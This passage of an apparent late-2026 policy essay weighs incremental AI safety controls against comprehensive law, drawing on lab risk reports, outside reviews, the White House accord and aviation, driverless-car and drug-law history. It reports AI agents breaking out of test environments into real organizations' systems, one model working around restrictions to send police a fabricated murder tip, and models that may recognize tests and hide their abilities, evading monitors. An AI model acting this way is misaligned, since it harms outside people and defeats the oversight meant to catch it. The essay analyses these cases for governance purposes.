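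When several companies supply parts of an AI system, each may hold only part of the evidence about a failure, as well as part of the responsibility. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the model's developer may have the model's written reasoning, the company that built the agent has the tool calls, and the customer knows what the database contained. Each can follow its own incident procedure and still not find the cause. Mumtaz and colleagues blame such poor coordination for many of the failures in their sample, though keyword searches cannot really show that it caused them.

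### Controls with the same weakness

Anthropic's risk report gives several reasons to think the chance of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low in July 2026. The models probably could not do much in secret, they were probably not severely misaligned in ways Anthropic had missed, and its safeguards would probably stop many of the harmful things they might try. If these reasons were independent, their chances of failing would multiply, as with the three controls above.

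Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had only Anthropic's internal report, so their review is an expert opinion on a written argument rather than a measurement.

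If they are right, most of the protection came from the models' limited capabilities, which Anthropic is working to overcome with each new model. A good record so far is also little evidence that the other layers work, because companies with excellent safeguards and companies with useless ones will have similar records as long as their models can't do much harm.

One weakness could also undermine several of Anthropic's reasons at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested might hide what it can do and behave better than usual, so the tests would underestimate its capabilities and overestimate its alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models often suspect they are being tested. Monitoring and incident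 investigation would not avoid this problem if they depend on the same things as the tests. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations afterwards as three parts of a single ability to oversee AI systems, which could get worse as a whole.

A misjudged threshold can also make several safeguards fail together, because every safeguard that waits for it will be late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Several companies have made this problem worse by measuring their risks relative to competitors, so that when one company lowers its standard, the others can have a reason to lower theirs.

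Outside reviewers are supposed to add an independent layer. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to do so. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic could also take away any authority METR has. These are good reasons to want other reviewers as well, but METR still criticized Anthropic in its October review, which called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

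The terms of the reviews may matter more than the friendships. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and didn't use it, but if companies can veto reviews, the public can't know how many unfavorable ones never appeared. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data and could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The terms improved within a few weeks, which is the kind of progress the controls-first view predicts.

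### Four layers around an undefined center

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). It is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of controls:

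1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor who also checks whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

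The last three of these four layers only check on the first, so they do not add three separate chances to catch a failure. If a company's controls don't cover some kind of failure, the internal team and the auditor can both truthfully report to the board that every control works as intended. In the formula, the extra layers lower m but do not change u. If the internal controls don't cover a fifth of failures, even a perfect auditor who sticks to the accord will not reduce the total share of failures missed below 20 percent.

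The companies set no dates in September. On December 3 they agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for the technical controls |
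| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have held a meeting of the board committee |

Each company therefore has to hire an auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to apply. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to monitoring models "around critical areas". IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, says nobody had yet fully defined those areas.

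A few days before the companies signed, the researcher Ajeya Cotra warned about this order of events in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without an equivalent of accounting standards, an auditor of AI controls will mostly have to rely on judgment.

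Hiring the auditor first has some merit, because a good auditor could tell a company that its standards are too narrow before the company adopts them. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking some of their own work, and one who objects too strongly may not get the next contract. If a government knew enough to define the critical areas itself, doing so would avoid both problems.

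The accord addresses two of the five gaps. It covers training as well as deployment, and its promise to keep models from hacking into systems responds to the summer's break-ins from test environments. It doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, including Microsoft and Amazon. Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that their leaders attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it.

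### Whether people have to find a gap before they can close it

Mark Zuckerberg, the accord's main drafter, told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Supporters of the controls-first view can strengthen this defense by arguing that people have to find gaps before they can close them, and that they find them by running controls and seeing what gets past. A legislature that wrote a complete framework in 2025 would probably have consulted the same experts as the companies did, and might well have produced a similar list, with weapons and cyberattacks on it and little about test environments.

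AISI's experience supports this. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1 it had resumed most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A long law on test environments would have taken much more time to pass and might have required the wrong changes.

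But AISI found a gap in its own laboratory, where it could change whatever it liked. People who find the other gaps usually don't have that power. A researcher who discovers that thousands of people are running a dangerous open-weight model can't make them keep logs, and a customer can't inspect how a developer uses its models internally.

Most of the five gaps were also visible without an accident. A rule about public release clearly leaves out internal use, and legislators choose their thresholds knowing that some developers will fall below them. The reply therefore explains very little of the delay in closing these gaps. Outside evaluators have started to examine internal use without waiting for a law. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. The pilot shows that such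 a control is practical, but it covered only four companies, all volunteers, for one month.

Developers who learn from whatever gets past their controls are also more likely to fix the gaps that cause visible trouble. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's break-ins, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the models. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, its developer has no reason to look further.

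Waiting for failures to appear is therefore a poor method for shared causes, and someone has to create the failures deliberately. Researchers could train a model to have a known fault, put it through a company's evaluations, monitoring and audit, and count how often it gets past all three. This would estimate c for that fault directly. This test is also a control in its own right, which a company could adopt next month without any framework.

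Gaps in coverage need a different remedy, because testing a company's controls will not reveal developers or uses that the controls do not reach. A legislature adding a single control could require the regulator to publish a yearly list of the models, companies and uses that fall outside it. The list would cost little to produce and would be useful even if Congress never passed anything larger. The regulator would need the power to ask companies about their internal models, because it could not list models it did not know about.

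## Whether incidents lead to better controls

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents entered the systems of real organizations during tests. These incidents should be an easy case for the controls-first view because the developers had records of what their agents did, they could change their own test environments without asking anyone, the damage was limited, and public embarrassment gave them a strong reason to act. If developers can't learn from failures under these conditions, hospitals and banks will probably do worse.

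### Seven months from failure to discovery

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three, the earliest from April. The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic told the firm and the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything.

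Anthropic had searched in a hurry and missed a fourth case, from January. It found the case in August while collecting records for METR, which had not yet begun its investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions and submitted forms on real websites, some run by government agencies. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report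 the incident. Based on the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police heard nothing for 81 days.

| What happened in 2026 | Date | Discovery | Disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | September 9 | Much wider search of old records |
| Three other Claude models did the same | From April | Anthropic, on July 24 | July 30 | Cyber evaluations stopped on July 23, and later resumed with live monitoring and stronger isolation |
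| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | July 18 | Anthropic, which told the police on October 7 | October 9 | Live internet access suspended in all internal evaluations |

Correction was much faster than detection. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of its search, but by then the January incident had gone unnoticed for about six months. The company had the evaluation records all along but, as it concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them. In the earlier model of learning between releases, this corresponds to excellent logging with very little investigation.

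The delay mattered because all four break-ins happened in tests built by the same firm, with the same kind of mistake in the network settings. If someone had read the January record that month, the other three might not have happened.

### A second explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." If so, it mainly had to fix the test environments. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers had rerun the worst case, involving Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record. They had also edited the evidence to make it clearer that the outside systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. It also regretted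 making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

If the investigation had ended in July, Anthropic might have closed the open connections and paid much less attention to its models' behavior. But waiting until September to say anything would have left other companies uninformed for another six weeks. A quick first account followed by a slower investigation is probably the right approach, as long as people expect the first account to be wrong in places.

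Some evidence suggests that later models are safer. When Anthropic rebuilt the worst incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic doesn't know how well these results carry over to the real world. It also found that biased reasoning had been declining across its released models for some time, so the incidents may not account for all of the improvement.

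The incidents exposed faults in particular controls. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution, but now they do. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as not real. The new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behavior in tests. Anthropic would have had trouble discovering this difference by studying its monitors on paper.

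In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive and reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it later admitted that "what this work missed was evaluations," especially those run by outside firms. This favors the controls-first view, because capable people with a wide mandate and plenty of money still overlooked a problem that a real failure later revealed.

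The false police tip is evidence against building governance one control at a time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but nobody had told it not to submit forms. Each prohibition was sensible, but together they didn't cover an obvious way to bother a stranger.

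Anthropic's corrections also stayed close to the failures that prompted them. Its August rules required cyber evaluations to run without internet access by default, but the false tip had come from a test of ordinary web browsing. A broader restriction came only in October, when Anthropic turned off live access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these." This fits Dror's comparison to an army that prepares very well for the previous war. All four break-ins and the false tip happened before the August corrections, so they can't show whether those corrections work.

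### What passed between companies

The most important lesson that passed between companies was to check for incidents of their own. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, and it then encouraged other developers to search too. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* appeared in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The order suggests that each disclosure encouraged the next, although only Anthropic's is known to have been prompted by an earlier one.

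Some technical lessons also spread. Anthropic used details that OpenAI had published to simulate the Hugging Face attack, and tested several of its own models in the simulation. Anthropic also wrote safety practices for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These organizations must verify that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation, state what is off limits, check that the task can be solved, and monitor the run as it happens. If a testing firm has several clients, all of them may benefit from these practices.

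AISI separately tightened its agents' internet access after its own incident. It had given them that access on purpose, so a rule about accidental connections wouldn't have helped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs with the model.

This chain of disclosures depended heavily on luck. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using its own AI models. OpenAI would have had trouble keeping the incident quiet after that, and its disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. If OpenAI's agents had entered a company with weaker defenses, Anthropic might not have done so until much later. No company had an agreed place to send a confidential warning. Outsiders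 still know little about most of the incidents because Anthropic released only one of the seven break-in records, partly to protect the victims.

METR's investigation should help with this. Anthropic gave it wide access to records and allowed employees to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. But Anthropic chose the investigator and did not have to appoint one.

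### What a count of incidents can't show

To learn from failures across the industry, people need to agree on what counts as a failure and report failures in comparable ways. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that they do neither. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The 2026 break-ins probably would not count as incidents under California's reporting law, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe.

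Even the number of incidents depends on the definition of an incident. Anthropic counts seven runs as four incidents because four of them attacked the same target. Someone interested in how often a model misbehaves would want to know about all seven runs.

Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a major gap. Mature industries that handle serious hazards routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. Automated monitors also miss many failures. In a study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the failures.

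Better reporting would still leave the question of what the totals mean. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a raw count mixes the danger of a system with how much people use it and how readily they report failures:

reports = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share reported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start using agents much more:

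| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harmful events per million hours | 40 | 10 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 4 | 20 |
| Harmful events | 40 | 100 |

Reports can rise fivefold even when an hour of use is only a quarter as dangerous as before and total harm is two and a half times as high. A developer needs the rate of harm per hour to decide whether its controls have improved, while a government needs the total to decide how many investigators to hire. Neither figure can be worked out from the number of reports.

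The wave of disclosures between July and October 2026 is poor evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous that summer. The Anthropic incidents with known dates happened between January and July, and the company reported them once it started looking for them.

Even a rate can mislead if the amount of use is badly defined. KRDO, a Colorado television station, reports that AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 came from the 43 runs with Mythos 5, so that model's rate was 21 percent. In Anthropic's first search, the rate was 6 runs out of 141,006, almost 5,000 times lower. The gap doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic's tests were, because AISI had switched on internet access, whereas Anthropic was counting runs in which a model might have obtained it.

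Abraham and colleagues borrow a partial solution from public health. Officials in an epidemic can't wait for perfect numbers, so experts combine the available data with their own judgment and declare which phase the disease is in. They propose six phases for AI harms, ranging from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. They also tried to infer the phases with statistics alone but found this inadequate for judging risk.

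A study of deepfakes shows how little data is available. It estimated how many people use deepfake software by counting the stars that programmers had given eight projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with older stars counting for less. A star doesn't necessarily mean that someone used the software, let alone committed fraud with it, but better data may not exist. Demand for an answer is also strong. When the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become a default business model, The Guardian reported it four days later as the finding of a study.

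### Driverless cars

Car use can be measured much better, because companies record the miles their vehicles drive. In California, companies testing driverless cars must also report collisions to the state. Press accounts alone would be a poor substitute for these records. Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database over nearly eleven years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days.

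The United States has governed driverless cars without a complete federal law on them. The federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes since 2021 and can order recalls, and California can suspend the permits it issues. In October 2023 a car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to the federal investigation. The system worked because California learned about the dragging from another agency and had the power to take the cars off the road.

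Waymo, now the leading robotaxi operator, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that number, and choosing comparable drivers takes judgment. But outsiders can check much of the analysis because Waymo publishes crash data and must also report crashes to the government.

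The data on deaths are weaker. At the national average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a small difference in luck could greatly change the result. If even that distance is barely enough to measure the rate of deaths, companies can't expect to measure the risk of AI catastrophes by counting them.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues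 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

This is a strong example for the controls-first view, because officials acted on near misses rather than deaths and restricted the cars only where the failure had occurred. They could do so because the power to suspend a permit already existed, and the power to order recalls dates from a 1966 law. The example therefore also supports the core-rules-first view, since legislators had decided who could stop a car long before anyone knew how a driverless one would fail. No agency, however, has similar authority over an AI company's internal tests.

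### Confidential reports from pilots

A lesson learned at one company may not reach another. On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew flying to Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. That crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

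The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 the reports went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details, studies the reports and sends out warnings. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it led to an accident or involved a crime. The program has received about two million reports.

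A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. In a 1974 law, Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so that it could criticize the FAA without answering to that department. It can investigate without an airline's invitation. Its job is to find causes rather than assign legal blame, and lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in damages suits. It can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the FAA has to reply to them within 90 days.

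This arrangement has drawbacks. Regulators give up some punishments, and the public doesn't find out who made a dangerous mistake. Investigations often take a year or more. And because reporting to NASA is voluntary, nobody can tell from the number of reports how common a hazard is. Researchers have the same problem with AI incidents.

Incident reports do not guarantee action. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. It was the first major fatal crash of a US passenger airliner in nearly 16 years. The National Transportation Safety Board found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but left the helicopter route where it was until after the collision.

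AI companies could copy the basic design. An engineer could report a near miss to a body that can't fine the company, and that body could warn other companies. Keeping the reporter anonymous would be harder than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline crews but only a handful of frontier developers, and a useful description of a failure might identify the model. Pilots also have an unusually strong personal interest in learning from other pilots' mistakes, since the same mistake could kill them.

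### The deaths before each drug law

American drug law improved after disasters, but very slowly. In 1901, diphtheria medicine contaminated with tetanus killed 13 children in St. Louis, and the next year Congress required makers of such products to be licensed. The broader Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed years of campaigning against adulterated food and secret ingredients in medicines, rather than one disaster. It banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs, but companies still didn't have to test a drug before selling it.

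In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company used a poisonous solvent in a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked the medicine's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration had legal grounds to seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't.

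Two things made it possible to learn from these deaths. The victims fell ill soon after taking a single product, so doctors could identify the cause. Inspectors could also trace the bottles through shipping records and prescriptions, much as investigators use an agent's logs, and they recovered most of what the company had made. In 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Reformers had been trying to pass a new law since 1933, so legislators had a bill to work from when the public demanded a law.

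The 1938 law later helped prevent a much larger disaster. From September 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to clear the sedative thalidomide because the safety evidence was inadequate. Thalidomide was already on sale in Europe, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, thousands of whom died at or soon after birth. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly because the manufacturer had been allowed to give samples to doctors as part of its trials.

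Congress tightened the law again in October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they couldn't sell it until the FDA approved it. Under the old law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency failed to object in time. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, largely about high prices, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story. Requiring proof of effectiveness wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The disaster gave Congress a reason to act, but much of the law's content came from a separate debate already under way.

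The new law also harmed patients, though these harms are harder to count. Sam Peltzman's "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after 1962, and argued that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law, and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little value. A poisoning by a bad drug can be investigated, but nobody reports a death caused by a good drug's late arrival, because the patient usually doesn't know that the delay was the cause.

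## Whether first steps lead to stronger ones

Congress strengthened American drug law several times over sixty years, and each law built on earlier ones. Supporters of the controls-first view expect AI controls to develop the same way. A first control gives officials and engineers practice and shows companies that they can operate under it. It also creates a group, such as auditors, who want to keep it, so the next control should be easier to pass.

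Skeptics predict that a first control will make stronger ones less likely. They expect the people who demanded action to be satisfied and stop pushing. They also expect companies to comply while the control costs them little, then get it loosened when the cost rises.

Some reforms in other fields have lasted, while others have eroded. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, new airlines started up and old ones rebuilt their routes, and soon almost nobody had an interest in restoring the old rules. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes in return for lower rates, but it created no comparable group to defend the bargain, and Congress gradually opened new loopholes. Patashnik concluded that a reform tends to last if it changes what people and companies have a stake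 in.

A voluntary control can also prevent a mandatory one. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000). Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so an industry can improve just enough that a campaign no longer seems worth the trouble. They found that companies cut toxic emissions more in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which suggests that the threat of a law partly motivated the cuts.

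### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company safety framework for frontier AI. It set out capability levels and the safeguards a model would need at each. If a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

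The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

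On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main argument was that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If it paused while others continued, it argued, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The new version also sets weaker future safeguards by default, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, the default was strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if rivals fell short. Security good enough to stop hackers working for a foreign government had been a requirement for more capable models, and became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic had also promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, it would explain how it had made the risks acceptable. It dropped that promise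 and raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it had already paid for and was running, but it gave up expensive ones it had not yet built.

It also added two controls. One is a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. The other is a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding.

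### What the promise achieved

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, led the work on version 3.0. In his account, he is explaining his employer's decision as well as his own, but he is fairly frank about what went wrong.

Karnofsky's best example of success is the safeguards Anthropic added in May 2025, which make it hard to trick a model into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, and engineers had to run them in the company's products without making the products slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without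 something much like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which Karnofsky considers good. It also focused their work on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal a large model. He is less sure this was the best use of their time.

The higher levels caused the most trouble. They seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. This is a serious problem for if-then commitments in general, because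 people will be less willing to see that they have crossed a tripwire as the required response becomes more drastic.

It is also hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold. According to Karnofsky, nine months after Anthropic added the May 2025 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite paying for a large randomized trial. A company that pauses at the start of such a long period of uncertainty may be unable to persuade anyone else to pause too.

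Anthropic learned from running its policy, and both predictions are partly right. The company became much better at safeguards against one kind of misuse. But it dropped its commitment to pause after learning what preparing for the next levels would take, and because it had never paused under the policy, it didn't find out what a pause would do.

The revision was also slow. In 2024 Karnofsky argued that companies could rewrite their policies much more easily than legislatures could amend laws. He began pushing for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and the company released it a year later. California took exactly a year to go from vetoing one frontier AI bill to signing the next.

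### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but warmed to it on closer study. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would make it fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

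They still thought a credible signal of danger had been lost. A pause would have been credible because Anthropic would have given up so much by stopping. A report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own roadmap, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. And if the real obstacle is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for regulation.

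The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy in practice, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. The old policy's exception applied when a rival reached a dangerous threshold first and Anthropic would add only a little to the risk, while the new policy allows Anthropic to get there first. Mowshowitz called the old policy an experiment in voluntary self-government, concluded that "the experiment is over," and argued that the broken promises would make later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments.

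Defenders answer, correctly, that the policy's text always reserved Anthropic's right to revise it, and that the exception made every commitment conditional. But Williams and Freund, who accept most of Anthropic's reasons, also say that Anthropic gave people the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct them. Some of the policy's public support came from that impression, so its wording is not a complete answer.

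The best evidence for the revision came later that year, in METR's critical October reviews of a Risk Report, a kind of document that version 3.0 had introduced. Outsiders therefore learned a good deal about Anthropic's internal use of its models even after the company had dropped its promise to pause. However, version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report, so the company agreed to these reviews voluntarily and could refuse future ones.

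### Six weeks in the winter of 2026

Mowshowitz had promised to admit his mistake publicly if Anthropic took an extended pause that significantly hurt its own interests. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

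No rule required any of this, so it supports Karnofsky's argument that a company can slow down when it sees a reason to, even without a promise to do so under conditions it wrote years earlier. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic would never again accept a delay once the promise was gone.

The delay will probably have little effect on the danger, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the six weeks. Two likely reasons are that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and that its competitors have not stopped. The security work might be worth much more than those two or three days, but outsiders will find it hard to tell.

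Six weeks is probably too short and too small a burden to count by Mowshowitz's standard. It fits the skeptical prediction that companies will accept controls as long as the burden is small, provided that six weeks counts as small.

Voluntary programs in other industries also have a poor record when nobody enforces them. American chemical companies launched a safety program called Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members agreed to follow codes of good practice, but for years the trade association had no real way to punish those that didn't. In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they improved more slowly.

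### The bill California vetoed and the one it signed

Laws are a better test of whether first steps lead anywhere, since a company can't drop one on its own. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, notes that the vetoed bill had a ban on dangerous deployments, mandatory audits and a dedicated board, and that SB 53 has none of them. The main provisions compare as follows:

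| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
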